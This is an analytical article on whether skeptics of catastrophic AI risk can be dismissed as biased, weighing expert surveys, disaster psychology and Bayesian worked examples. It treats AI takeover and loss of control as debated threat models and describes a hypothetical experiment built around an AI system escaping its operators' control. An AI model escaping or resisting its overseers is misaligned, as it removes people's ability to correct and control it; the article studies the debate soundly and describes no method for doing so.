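# Bias and incentive charges against skeptics of catastrophic AI risk

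## What the charge claims and what it must show

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Some researchers think artificial intelligence could well cause one. Skeptics think this is impossible, very unlikely, or too remote to deserve priority. The two sides mostly make first-order arguments, which are about AI itself: what machines will be able to do, how fast they will improve, and whether people can keep control of them. They also argue about each other. Risk believers, who think AI-caused catastrophe is likely enough to require action now, often attribute skeptics' doubts to complacency, wishful thinking, salary, fear or ignorance. Each of these explanations is a debunking charge, a claim that someone holds a view because of something that has little to do with whether it is true.

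Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society and publishes *Skeptic* magazine, has been accused of bias. He said he doubted AI doom because "all such doomsday scenarios involve a long sequence of if-then contingencies", and the failure of any one of them would prevent the apocalypse. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quoted the remark as an example of the "professional skeptic". He wrote that members of skeptic organizations are professionally disposed to question everything, so nobody should be surprised when they question claims about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He did not discuss whether the sequence is long or which of its steps might fail.

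Yampolskiy lists six types of skeptic: professional doubters, people with no training in the field, AI researchers whose expertise lies outside safety, people who have not read the literature, people who know only weak versions of the arguments, and people with a conflict of interest or a cognitive bias. He means no insult by the list and calls skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings". The list omits people who have read the best arguments and found a real fault in them, although Yampolskiy grants later in the paper that some skepticism is "intellectual" and aims at the truth.

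### Four kinds of skepticism

"Skeptic" covers at least four positions, and a bias that explains one of them may have no bearing on the next.

Some people think the catastrophe cannot happen, usually because they think the machines that would cause it cannot exist. Yampolskiy's catalogue of skeptical objections includes "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "Self-Improvement is Impossible" among its thirteen technical objections. Few researchers seem to go this far. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 3.9% said that nobody could ever build artificial general intelligence, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The pollsters defined it as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The figure is rough because the sample is small.

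Others accept that such machines may come but still think a catastrophe very unlikely. Their objections in the catalogue include that people can always turn a machine off, that AI can remain a mere tool, and that a machine won't have a drive for self-preservation unless someone programs it in. A person can hold any of these views and still expect superintelligence soon.

A skeptic may also think the danger is real but too far off to worry about now. In the Cybernews poll, 12.7% put superintelligence more than 25 years away. Without disputing that forecast, Yampolskiy answers that methods for making AI safe might take even longer to develop.

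The last position is that other harms matter more. This is a judgment about priorities, compatible with almost any probability of catastrophe. Someone could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still prefer to work on surveillance or fraud because they think nobody yet knows how to reduce that risk.

Anyone who brings a charge of bias or incentive has to name the position it is meant to explain, because a charge that fits one skeptical position may not fit another. People who bring charges against "skeptics" in general rarely do this. The absurdity heuristic, the habit of treating a claim as false because it sounds bizarre, might well explain why a person calls superintelligence impossible, but not why someone who grants a 10% risk ranks fraud above it. A researcher whose shares depend on rapid AI development has a financial motive to call catastrophe unlikely, but a critic who wants strict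 rules for AI companies because of the harm they do today is arguing against that interest.

Yampolskiy's remaining classes contain different kinds of objections. His safety class includes both the objection that nobody can do useful safety work today and the objection that AI can never be safe, which is a reason for more alarm. His ethics class includes "Let the Smarter Beings Win", whose adherents may expect humanity to lose and not mind. The six entries in his "Biased Objections" class include "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried". Someone might repeat this factual claim out of bias, but that doesn't determine whether it is true, and researchers have run surveys that bear on it.

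### What AI researchers answer

Experts are far from unanimous that the risk is high. If nearly all of them thought so, a skeptic's dissent might call for a special explanation. The best-known evidence on expert opinion comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that critics have faulted for its funding. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has led its survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

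*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 edition of a survey, answered by 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), because a minority gave very high numbers. Grace and her colleagues gave different groups different wordings of the question. Depending on the wording, the median was 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. Optimism about AI is also different from skepticism about catastrophe. While 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of those optimists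 put at least a 5% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction.

AI Impacts published the next edition in September 2026, using answers that researchers gave in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, and 26% answered 25% or more. The commentator Richard Hanania adds in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the respondents put the probability at 1% or less. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything and that an outsider can do little with its numbers. The spread matters for the debunking charge because about as many researchers answered 1% or less as answered 25% or more, so a low answer is not in itself evidence of bias or self-interest.

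These figures are less reliable than their decimals suggest. For the latest edition, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10% of the recipients replied, and 1,580 responses went into the analysis. Portfolio reports the survey team's warning that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the team drew its addresses. Self-selection can change such figures substantially. When an audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered an adapted version of the 2023 question, the median fell in the 40–60% range, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 survey for participation bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about bias by seniority or region but less so about bias by attitude.

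The wording of a question also affects the estimates. In 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The two events are nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the 69-year gap. People whose date for full automation can shift by decades with the wording probably have no firm probability of extinction either, and some may have given a number only because the survey asked for one. Other experts decline to give a number. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and experts about catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60–80%,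 others thought it low and the evidence very weak, and a further group said that too little is known for any estimate. Members of that last group are skeptics only if they also conclude that the matter can wait.

A much-quoted survey from University College London seems to point the other way. Researchers there asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the answers by hand. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of the 3,718 answers in their table. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Another 4.0% concerned a related worry, the alignment and control of AI. Ananya Karanam presents these results as correcting media hype about extinction in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

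The 3.4% figure is a fair corrective to headlines about what researchers talk about, but it is very weak evidence of how probable they think extinction is, because the question was open and invited one leading worry. A researcher who is certain that AI will spread falsehoods and puts extinction at 10% may well write "misinformation", while a colleague who puts extinction at one in a thousand but finds the thought unbearable writes "extinction". The table would count only the colleague as worried about extinction. Karanam herself values the answers for what they reveal about current perceptions of risk and disclaims any predictive power for them. Portfolio reports that 83% of the 2024 AI Impacts respondents thought AI-spread falsehood worth substantial or extreme concern, against 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals, yet the same group's median probability of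 extinction or disempowerment was 10%. So the 3.4% figure is not proof that researchers dismiss the risk, nor is it grounds for treating the other 96.6% as skeptics whose thinking needs explaining.

Researchers readily explain other people's views by what caused them. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 44% answered "to a large extent" and another 11% "almost entirely." People can easily find a causal story for whichever side they reject, but a good charge also needs premises that someone has established.

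### The five premises

Suppose someone who believes in catastrophic AI risk accuses a skeptic of doubting it only because of some bias or interest. The charge weakens the skeptic's view only if all of the following are true.

1. The cause operates in this person, on this subject.
2. It pushes him toward doubt.
3. It would push him toward doubt whether or not the risk were real.
4. It explains most of his doubt.
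5. He has no adequate independent reasons for doubting.

People who bring the charge usually support it by pointing out that a bias exists. Yampolskiy, for example, writes that most people, including AI researchers, are subject to optimism bias (expecting better outcomes than the evidence supports, usually for oneself) and confirmation bias (reading new information as support for what one already thinks). But if most people have a bias, most people who believe in the risk have it too. To blame the disagreement on that bias, the accuser has to show that it is stronger in skeptics. Confirmation bias has the further problem that it reinforces whatever view a person already holds, whether doubt or worry.

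The charge depends largely on whether the cause would produce doubt regardless of the facts, since even true beliefs have causes. Years of building AI systems may make an engineer doubt that they are about to take over the world, and this may be because the work has taught her what they cannot do. In that case, her experience is both a cause of her doubt and a reason for it. A financial interest in stock options is different, because the options supply no information about the danger. Shermer's professional habit of doubt is a harder case. It would be damning if it made him doubt everything forever, but he announced in *Scientific American* in 2006 that evidence had changed his mind about man-made global warming, which he had previously doubted, so his habit of doubt can yield to evidence.

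A cause may explain only part of someone's doubt, and the natural way to test how much is to look at people in whom the cause is absent. If doubt came mainly from corporate pay, academics ought to be markedly more worried than people in industry. In the UCL survey, about the same share of both groups named existential risk as their main worry. This is weak evidence, given what the question measured, but it is the right kind. Showing that a bias supplies a third of someone's doubt is useful, but it does not discredit the rest.

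Most charges run into trouble because the skeptic has generally stated independent reasons. Shermer's argument about sequences of events is an example. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn, and each is 70% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a probability of about 17%. At 30% for each step, it is about 0.2%. Risk believers can reply that there are many routes to disaster, so blocking one sequence doesn't reduce the risk much, and Yampolskiy says this earlier in his paper. The two sides would then be arguing about the number of routes and the odds at each step, neither of which depends on Shermer's job.

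Even people who make the charge tend to concede that some skeptics have reasons for their view. Yampolskiy reserves the word "denial" for people who reject the risks of existing AI systems. He thinks "skepticism" is a fairer word for doubts about future superintelligence, since the evidence is weaker and nobody can yet test such systems. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes how technical audiences react when they first hear of the risk. Russell charitably attributes some of their denials to wishful thinking but calls others "more substantial".

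### If all five hold

Philosophers have discussed how a person should respond to learning that one of their beliefs has an embarrassing history. A standard case is the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that he accepted a certain distinction in the philosophy of language because he had studied at Oxford, and that he would probably have rejected it had he gone to Harvard. Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), argues that such a discovery has surprisingly little force of its own. When it should make someone doubt a belief, the reason is something more familiar, such as learning that equally able people disagree or that beliefs formed in this way tend to be wrong. On White's account, someone who says "you only think that because you are an optimist" must still give some reason to think that optimists get this sort of question wrong.

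Katia Vavova, in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), proposes that a person should revise his confidence in a belief to the extent that he has good independent reason to think he is mistaken about it. The bias charge must supply such a reason, and the reason is independent only if it does not rest on the belief in dispute. The skeptic therefore cannot answer the charge by saying that the risk is low and so his bias led him to the truth, nor can the believer support it by saying that the danger is obvious and only bias could blind anyone to it. Vavova also distinguishes having good reason to think oneself mistaken from merely lacking independent proof that one is reliable. If lacking such proof were enough to require revision, hardly any belief would survive, including the accuser's.

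Evidence of bias is higher-order evidence, which means it concerns how reliable someone's judgment is on a question and carries no information about AI. Even if every premise of a charge is true, the charge cannot establish how high the risk is. Suppose a skeptic who puts the risk at 1% comes to accept all five premises about himself. He should stop relying on the judgment that produced the 1% and adopt whatever estimate the remaining evidence supports, which might be 5% or 30%.

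### How far an estimate should move

The same limit applies to an onlooker deciding how much weight to give a skeptic's word. Suppose the risk from AI is either high or low, and the onlooker starts with a 20% probability that it is high. A well-informed skeptic then says that it is low.

If the skeptic is reliable, he is much likelier to say this when it is true. Say he denies the risk with probability 0.8 if it is low and 0.2 if it is high. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is, equals 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4 in favor of low risk. By Bayes' rule the new probability of high risk is

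(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.04 / 0.68 ≈ 6%.

A biased skeptic would probably deny the risk in either case, say with probability 0.9 if it is low and 0.75 if it is high. The ratio of these probabilities is only 1.2, and the probability of high risk becomes 0.15 / 0.87, or about 17%. The table shows these results alongside two other cases.

| How the skeptic behaves | Chance of denial if risk is low | Chance of denial if risk is high | Likelihood ratio for low risk | Probability of high risk after the denial |
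|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 6% |
| Biased toward denial | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Denies equally often either way | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Denies more often when risk is high | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 23% |

An onlooker who trusted the skeptic and lowered their estimate from 20% to 6% should raise it to 17% on learning of the bias. The estimate rises because the skeptic's opinion has lost most of its value as evidence of safety, though this can feel like discovering a danger. Even if the bias were complete, the estimate would only return to 20%, and the onlooker would need an argument about AI to go higher.

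The estimate also depends on how many skeptics there are and whether their errors are connected. If ten people with the same weak reliability judged independently, their combined ratio would be 1.2 to the tenth power, or about 6.2, and their joint denial would lower the estimate to about 4%. Even fairly biased testimony adds up when the errors are unconnected. If one shared cause makes all ten answer alike, their joint denial is no stronger evidence than one person's, and the estimate stays at 17%. Anyone who makes the charge against a whole profession therefore needs to show that its members' errors have a common source, not just that each member has some bias.

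Even a biased skeptic's concessions are worth hearing. The biased skeptic above stays silent or admits the danger with probability 0.25 if the risk is high and 0.10 if it is low. If he admits it, the onlooker's estimate should rise from 20% to about 38%.

The estimate can rise above 20% only in the last case in the table, where the cause of denial grows stronger as the danger grows. Fear might work like this, if people are most inclined to deny the worst threats. So might money, if the most dangerous systems were also the most profitable. Denial would then be weak evidence of danger, and with the table's numbers it would raise the estimate to 23%. Yampolskiy's comparison with the tobacco industry, whose representatives assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, would be an example only if companies with harmful products deny harm *more often* than companies with harmless ones,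 which also deny harm, and do so sincerely. Without comparing the two groups, an onlooker can at most justify ignoring the manufacturer's word, which leaves the estimate at 20%.

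## Normalcy bias

Normalcy bias means underrating a disaster, or reacting late to it, because one has never experienced anything like it. Disaster researchers use the term to explain why residents ignore flood warnings and why office workers linger in burning buildings. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems, applies the term to AI in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. It says that about 80% of people show symptoms of the bias during disasters, and that survivors of the September 11 attacks waited six minutes on average before leaving the World Trade Center. It adds: "This is currently happening with AI."

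The charge of normalcy bias fits skeptics who think a catastrophe is very unlikely or too distant to matter now. It hardly applies to those who argue on technical grounds that superintelligence cannot exist, or to those who accept the risk but give priority to addressing fraud.

### Floods and evacuations

The clearest cases involve floods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to argue at length that advanced AI could destroy humanity, notes in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) that people refuse to buy flood insurance even when subsidies bring it far below a fair price. He takes his explanation from the geographer Robert Kates, who suggested in 1962 that people cannot picture floods that have never occurred. Kates called people on flood plains "very much prisoners of their experience". Recent floods appeared to set an upper limit on the losses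 that managers thought worth worrying about.

Ian Burton and colleagues reported a related effect in 1978. Dams and levees make floods rarer, which apparently makes people feel safe and take fewer precautions. The damage from each remaining flood then grows so much that average yearly damage rises. For example, if a levee cuts floods from one every five years to one every twenty-five, but each flood does ten times as much damage, the yearly average doubles.

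Yudkowsky infers that people assume future hazards will be no larger than the small ones they know. He suggests that they may therefore underestimate the risk of extinction, which humanity has never experienced. But he also describes a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, which found that people severely overestimate how often rare causes of death occur, and a follow-up study, which found that such errors correlated strongly with newspaper coverage. People may underestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe because one has never happened, or overestimate it because novels, films and headlines have covered it so often. The flood studies cannot show which effect is larger.

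The evacuation evidence is more mixed than PauseAI's summary suggests. *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited* (Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2015) reviews studies of people who escaped from the World Trade Center. In the largest, Robyn Gershon and colleagues questioned 1,444 occupants, and 70% said they had left because they judged the situation dangerous. Those who thought it serious had 3.78 times the odds of leaving sooner. This fits the idea that underrating a danger slows people down. However, another study in the review, of 803 occupants, found no direct effect of perceived risk on delay. Both studies relied on survivors' memories of what they had thought. An average wait of six minutes could mean that people disbelieved the danger, were looking for colleagues, or were trying to find out what had happened.

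People can also accept that a hazard is real and still do nothing. In Hiroshima Prefecture, where a landslide killed 75 people in 2014, the share of residents who had checked shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2% in 2015 to 57.2% in 2018. *Can nudges save lives?* reports that only 0.74% of residents evacuated during the heavy rains of 2018.

### Is it one effect?

PauseAI names no study for its 80% figure. The Japanese Red Cross Society's *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness* gives a similar figure, 70 to 80%, but for people who are stunned and don't know how to respond. Someone who freezes may have no doubt about the danger. So "normalcy bias" can refer to a homeowner who declines insurance, a worker who shuts down her computer before leaving, and a man who cannot move. There is little reason to think a single mechanism explains all three.

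Researchers disagree about the concept of normalcy bias. Sawada, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Disaster Prevention Weather Information and Residents' Awareness*, still call it a significant barrier to protective action. Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, accepts that the concept is central to disaster psychology. But he argues that the bias is weak when people face an alert and mostly develops afterwards, as they try to make sense of what happened. For example, a resident who stayed to finish dinner seems to have been in denial once everyone knows that the river burst its banks.

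An experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, which Yudkowsky describes in the same chapter, shows how strong hindsight bias can be. They asked people whether a city should have guarded against a flood caused by a blocked drawbridge, and told them that the city was negligent if the foreseeable probability of a flood exceeded 10%. Of those who were given only what the city knew beforehand, 76% thought precautions were unnecessary. Of those who were also told that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent. Instructions to avoid hindsight bias made no difference. People who collect stories of ignored warnings after a disaster also know the outcome, as the second group did.

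The individual findings are therefore better supported than the general concept. People do neglect the risk of floods larger than those they remember, and some do evacuate buildings late. Neither finding shows that people have a general disposition to disbelieve in disasters, let alone that 80% of them share it.

### The smoke-filled room

Bibb Latané and John Darley ran an experiment in 1968 that avoids the problem of hindsight. While students filled out questionnaires in a room, the experimenters piped in white vapor that looked like smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When a student sat with two actors told to look unconcerned, the rate fell to 10%. In five of eight groups made up of three real participants, nobody reported the vapor, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

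If students in groups of three had each decided independently and been as likely to report the smoke as students who were alone, at least one person would have reported it in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone actually reported it in three of the eight groups, or 38%. The sample is small, but the gap is very large. The comparison with students who were alone also shows that company caused the inaction, so something other than evidence was affecting people's behavior, regardless of how dangerous the smoke was.

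Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) applies the result to AI. In his view, people in the room don't want to look panicky, so they try to appear calm while they check how others are reacting, and each takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. He says a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving. He argues that no future development will serve as such an alarm for artificial general intelligence, and that people who put off safety work until they see a clear sign may wait until it is too late. He had read several replications and expected the result to survive psychology's replication crisis, though he attached a "maybe-not marker" to it.

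In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021), who leads the AI Impacts surveys, tentatively grants that fear of embarrassment suppresses caution, but denies that alarms cure it. She points to a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm was also ringing. The person who was alone got up to investigate, while the people sitting with actors stayed where they were. She thinks real alarms work largely by waking sleepers, making an unbearable noise, and giving people an order from an authority, which they can obey without seeming afraid. She also notes that Latané and Darley preferred a simpler explanation than embarrassment: when others are relaxed, people fail to interpret the smoke as a possible danger.

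Grace describes concern as growing slowly. Someone smells something and mentions it, another person goes to look, and a few people risk looking foolish, which makes it easier for the rest. A few scientists' worries about recombinant DNA grew into the Asilomar conference on its hazards without any single event that freed everyone from embarrassment. Other scientists opposed them to the end. Concern about the ozone layer also began with small groups, and countries banned the chemicals responsible after the US National Academy of Sciences backed the hypothesis in 1976. These examples show that societies can act without an alarm, but Grace chose cases she knew about and did not count the dangers that people ignored. She advises correcting for a bias toward nonchalance and continuing to read the evidence. She does not think someone who had decided to do nothing about AI should start acting just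 because there is no alarm.

If embarrassment were holding down researchers' estimates, they should give higher figures in private than in public. Researchers answer the AI Impacts surveys individually, and the median there was 5% or 10%. Grace cites the 5% figure as something worried people can point to so that they aren't relying on their own judgment alone. The surveys are less useful for explaining away the low answers, because a researcher who puts the risk at 1% on a questionnaire isn't answering in front of her colleagues, although their calm may have influenced her long before she answered.

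### From floods to AI

In the flood and evacuation studies, people underestimated a hazard whose existence nobody disputes. The river had flooded before and would flood again, and aircraft had hit the towers. In the laboratory study, the "smoke" was not smoke, so the students who stayed were right that nothing was burning, though staying was unwise. AI skeptics dispute whether a comparable hazard exists, or whether it is large enough to matter.

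In his essay, Yudkowsky credits Stuart Russell with observing that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. This is a good reply to someone who accepts that the ship is coming but thinks thirty years is too far off to worry about. But a commenter under the essay objected that fire alarms exist because fires are frequent and observable, and that the space industry has no alarm for alien invasion because nobody has seen the first ship. A believer who accuses this commenter of normalcy bias assumes the point in dispute unless they also give evidence that the danger is real, which requires a first-order argument about AI.

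Skeptics can also reply that expecting things to continue as before is usually right. Yudkowsky could not remember a time when he left a building because of an alarm and there was a fire. The Japan Disasters Digital Archive's *Be aware of gap between recognition and action to improve disaster preparedness* describes the bias as a stabilizing function that keeps people from worrying too much about small things. Even PauseAI concedes that every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong.

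The reply is sound but incomplete, because being right most of the time is easy when disasters are rare. On a plain that floods about once a century, someone who predicts every January that there will be no flood that year will be right about 99 times in 100, even if he knows nothing about rivers. His record supports a low yearly probability of flooding, but whether he should build there also depends on how much damage a flood would do. A low average rate of floods also helps little in judging a new hazard, whose frequency nobody has had time to observe.

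### How much a clean record shows

Suppose an activity has gone on for 50 years without a disaster, and that the probability of one is the same every year, with each year independent of the others. If that probability is *p*, the chance of 50 clean years is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make a record this clean only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

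A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean years, which gives 6% here. It fails for very short records, so the table uses the full formula.

| Years without a disaster | 95% upper bound on the yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

The bound is the highest yearly risk that the record does not rule out, not an estimate of the actual risk. Two clean years with a new technology rule out only yearly risks above 78%, and even 50 clean years leave room for a risk that airline passengers would not accept.

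Yudkowsky's chapter uses an example from the writer Nassim Taleb to show how this can mislead a professional. A trader went six years without a bad quarter and earned close to $80 million, then lost $300 million in a single catastrophe. By the same formula, those 24 good quarters are compatible with about a 12% chance of ruin in each.

A clean record should still lower an onlooker's estimate of the risk, and a longer record should lower it more. Suppose the onlooker thinks the yearly risk from some technology is either 5% or 0.1%, and initially gives the higher figure a 20% probability. Three clean years are only 1.16 times as probable if the risk is 0.1% as they are if it is 5%, so the 20% falls to about 18%. Fifty clean years are about 12 times as probable at the lower risk, so the 20% falls to 2%.

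Inferring safety from the past assumes that the coming years will resemble it. A skeptic may say that people have used computers for generations without losing control of the world, but nearly all of that record concerns machines that could not have taken control even if something had gone badly wrong. If the danger comes only with systems that can plan and act for long periods without supervision, the relevant record begins when people started using such systems. Skeptics may be right that the new machines are like the old ones in the respects that matter, but they have to argue for this, since the record cannot establish it. Anyone able to consult the record will also find no human extinction in it, because an extinction would leave nobody to look. Smaller accidents leave witnesses, so the record is more informative about them.

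A past record is good evidence when it is long, comes from conditions like those in dispute, and would have shown a failure if one had occurred. Relying on it becomes normalcy bias when a person assumes, as Kates's managers did, that nothing will be worse than the worst event so far, even though the record can't support that conclusion. A skeptic who cites three quiet years as proof of safety is making this mistake. Doubting the risk on the grounds that AI systems will remain easy to switch off is a different argument, which may be right or wrong but isn't normalcy bias.

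### An observation that would separate them

It is often hard to tell which of these a person is doing. After the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, Dennis Mileti and Paul O'Brien surveyed 734 people in San Francisco and 918 in Santa Cruz County, where the damage was much greater. Santa Cruz residents were more likely to take protective action when officials warned of aftershocks. *Communication about environmental health risks*, a review that describes the survey, suggests that people who had suffered little damage may have been biased toward thinking the aftershocks would spare them too. But a house that has stood through the main shock will probably stand through a smaller one, so a reasonable person in San Francisco would also have worried less.

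Near misses could help show whether skeptics are using the past as evidence or have normalcy bias. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* describes research in which people treated a near miss as a success and then judged similar situations safer. An experimenter could give AI skeptics a report of an AI system that escaped its operators' control but did no lasting harm. Half of them, chosen at random, would read that a safeguard had stopped it as designed, and the other half that an engineer had happened to notice it in time. Skeptics who use the past as evidence should be more worried if the system was stopped by luck than if the safeguard worked. Skeptics with normalcy bias should be about equally reassured by either report, because neither incident ended in disaster.

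## The absurdity heuristic

People also dismiss dangers because they sound ridiculous. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes the absurdity heuristic as the opposite of the better-known habit of judging something probable because it looks typical. The less an event resembles what people expect from its supposed cause, the less probable they think it is. His examples include an egg unscrambling itself, dead people coming back to life, and machines thinking.

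He accepts that the habit usually works, since most objects do not fall upward. It becomes a bias when someone sticks to a surface impression despite better information. A person who knows why objects fall can calculate that a helium balloon will rise, and should trust the calculation. Statistics can also be a reason to reject an impression. Impressions are a poor guide over fifty years or so because so much of ordinary life changes. In 1913, accusers called the radio pioneer Lee de Forest a fraud for saying that the human voice would cross the Atlantic before many years had passed.

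Yudkowsky concludes that people who called predictions absurd over the last few centuries would have predicted better by saying "I don't know". A commenter replied that he had picked his cases from the absurd-sounding things that later happened. Suppose ten predictions sound absurd and one comes true. A forecaster who said "I don't know" and gave each a 50% chance would have given this outcome a probability of about 0.001 (0.5¹⁰). One who gave each 1% would have given it about 0.009, and one who gave each 10% about 0.039. So 1% was a better forecast than "I don't know", and 10% was better still. Yudkowsky is right only about people who use "absurd" to mean a probability below about one in 1,000, or about periods in which far more of the strange predictions came true.

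### Improbable, fictional or unreal

Someone who calls an AI takeover absurd may mean that it is improbable given everything else they know about the world. This is a legitimate reason for doubt. It is a judgment of prior probability, which is how likely a claim is before one examines the specific evidence for it.

They may instead mean that it sounds like a film. Screenwriters choose plots to entertain, so a film about murderous robots is hardly evidence for or against real ones. If a worried person got the idea from the film, his worry is weaker evidence of danger, but this doesn't make the danger any smaller.

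Or they may mean that the danger does not feel real, even though they can't fault the argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes his own experience of this in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). When someone mentioned the risk to him at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the movie *I, Robot*. He later came to take the argument seriously, but he still could not picture the event. He asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked, how to imagine an AI killing everyone, and was told "whirling knives". Nuclear war, by contrast, made him think of charred cities, and a pandemic of body bags.

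How easily people can picture a danger depends largely on what they have already seen. Carlsmith quotes Katja Grace's remark that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. Real dangers also feel abstract in advance, so the feeling is weak evidence that a danger is imaginary. Carlsmith still thinks people who believe something without feeling it should stop and wonder why.

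### The case for dismissing strange claims

Nobody has time to examine every alarming idea. David Krueger, in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, suggests that machine learning researchers may be right not to look into this one if they have seen only a few headlines. Krueger, an AI researcher who takes the risk seriously himself, lists eight rules of thumb that would lead such a person to move on:

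- Only outsiders such as Elon Musk are worried.
- People who predict doom from new technology have a poor record.
- Nobody can explain concretely how the disaster would happen.
- The idea comes from science fiction.
- No test could prove it false.
- Extreme predictions seldom come true.
- The AI systems that the researcher trains are "dumb as doorknobs".
- The danger is too far off for anyone to foresee its details.

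Some readers complained that the heuristics in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* were strawmen, since Krueger himself doesn't believe that only outsiders worry. But a commenter on the original post found six of the eight compelling even after learning the arguments. He left out the two about outsiders and science fiction, which concern where the idea comes from. The other six bear at least loosely on whether it is true.

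A strange claim may also come with a good argument, but good arguments for false conclusions are common. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) recalls a friend complaining that job applicants lacked "the basic skill of believing arguments". Alexander thinks lacking this skill often protects people. He had read several eccentric theories of ancient history and found each convincing, although they contradicted one another. Since he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in that field, he decided to trust the professors. *Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument* similarly argues that even very good theories have a mixed record, while human progress has been steady, so a clever theory of AI doom should not easily outweigh the trend.

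Deferring to experts is sensible in ancient history, where professors largely agree. AI researchers are deeply divided about the risk of catastrophe, as the AI Impacts surveys show, so someone who defers to them should be unsure and cannot cite an expert consensus that such a catastrophe is an absurd idea.

### What a rejection is worth

In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander asks how to avoid being like the man who hears about evolution, says that monkeys can't turn into humans, and refuses to think any further. The man's rule of thumb may be a good one, but a worked example shows how a rule can be right nearly every time and still tell him little about evolution.

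Suppose that 10 of 1,000 strange claims are true, and that a person rejects as absurd 95% of the false claims and 60% of the true ones. On average, the claims divide as follows.

| | Rejected | Accepted for a closer look | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| False claims | 940.5 | 49.5 | 990 |
| Share that is true | 0.6% | 7.5% | 1% |

When this person rejects a claim, he is right 99.4% of the time, so he has good reason to feel that his instinct never fails. But he would have been right 99% of the time if he had rejected all 1,000 claims without listening to any. Nearly all of his success comes from the base rate, and his instinct lowers the probability that a rejected claim is true only from 1% to 0.6%.

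The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.60, or about 1.6 in favor of the claim being false. If other evidence gave a claim a 20% probability, his sense that it was absurd should lower that probability to about 14%, assuming his instinct were equally reliable on claims of that kind. A person who goes from 20% to nearly zero is counting the rarity of true strange claims a second time, after evidence has already distinguished this one from the rest.

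The same instinct is very useful for deciding what to read. It cuts 1,000 claims to about 54 and raises the share that are true more than sevenfold. This supports Krueger's busy researcher, who only wants to know whether to spend an afternoon on the subject. It gives much less support to someone who concludes that the risk is negligible, especially since the instinct also rejects six of the ten true claims. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real rates for claims about technology.

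### Coffee and the record of false alarms

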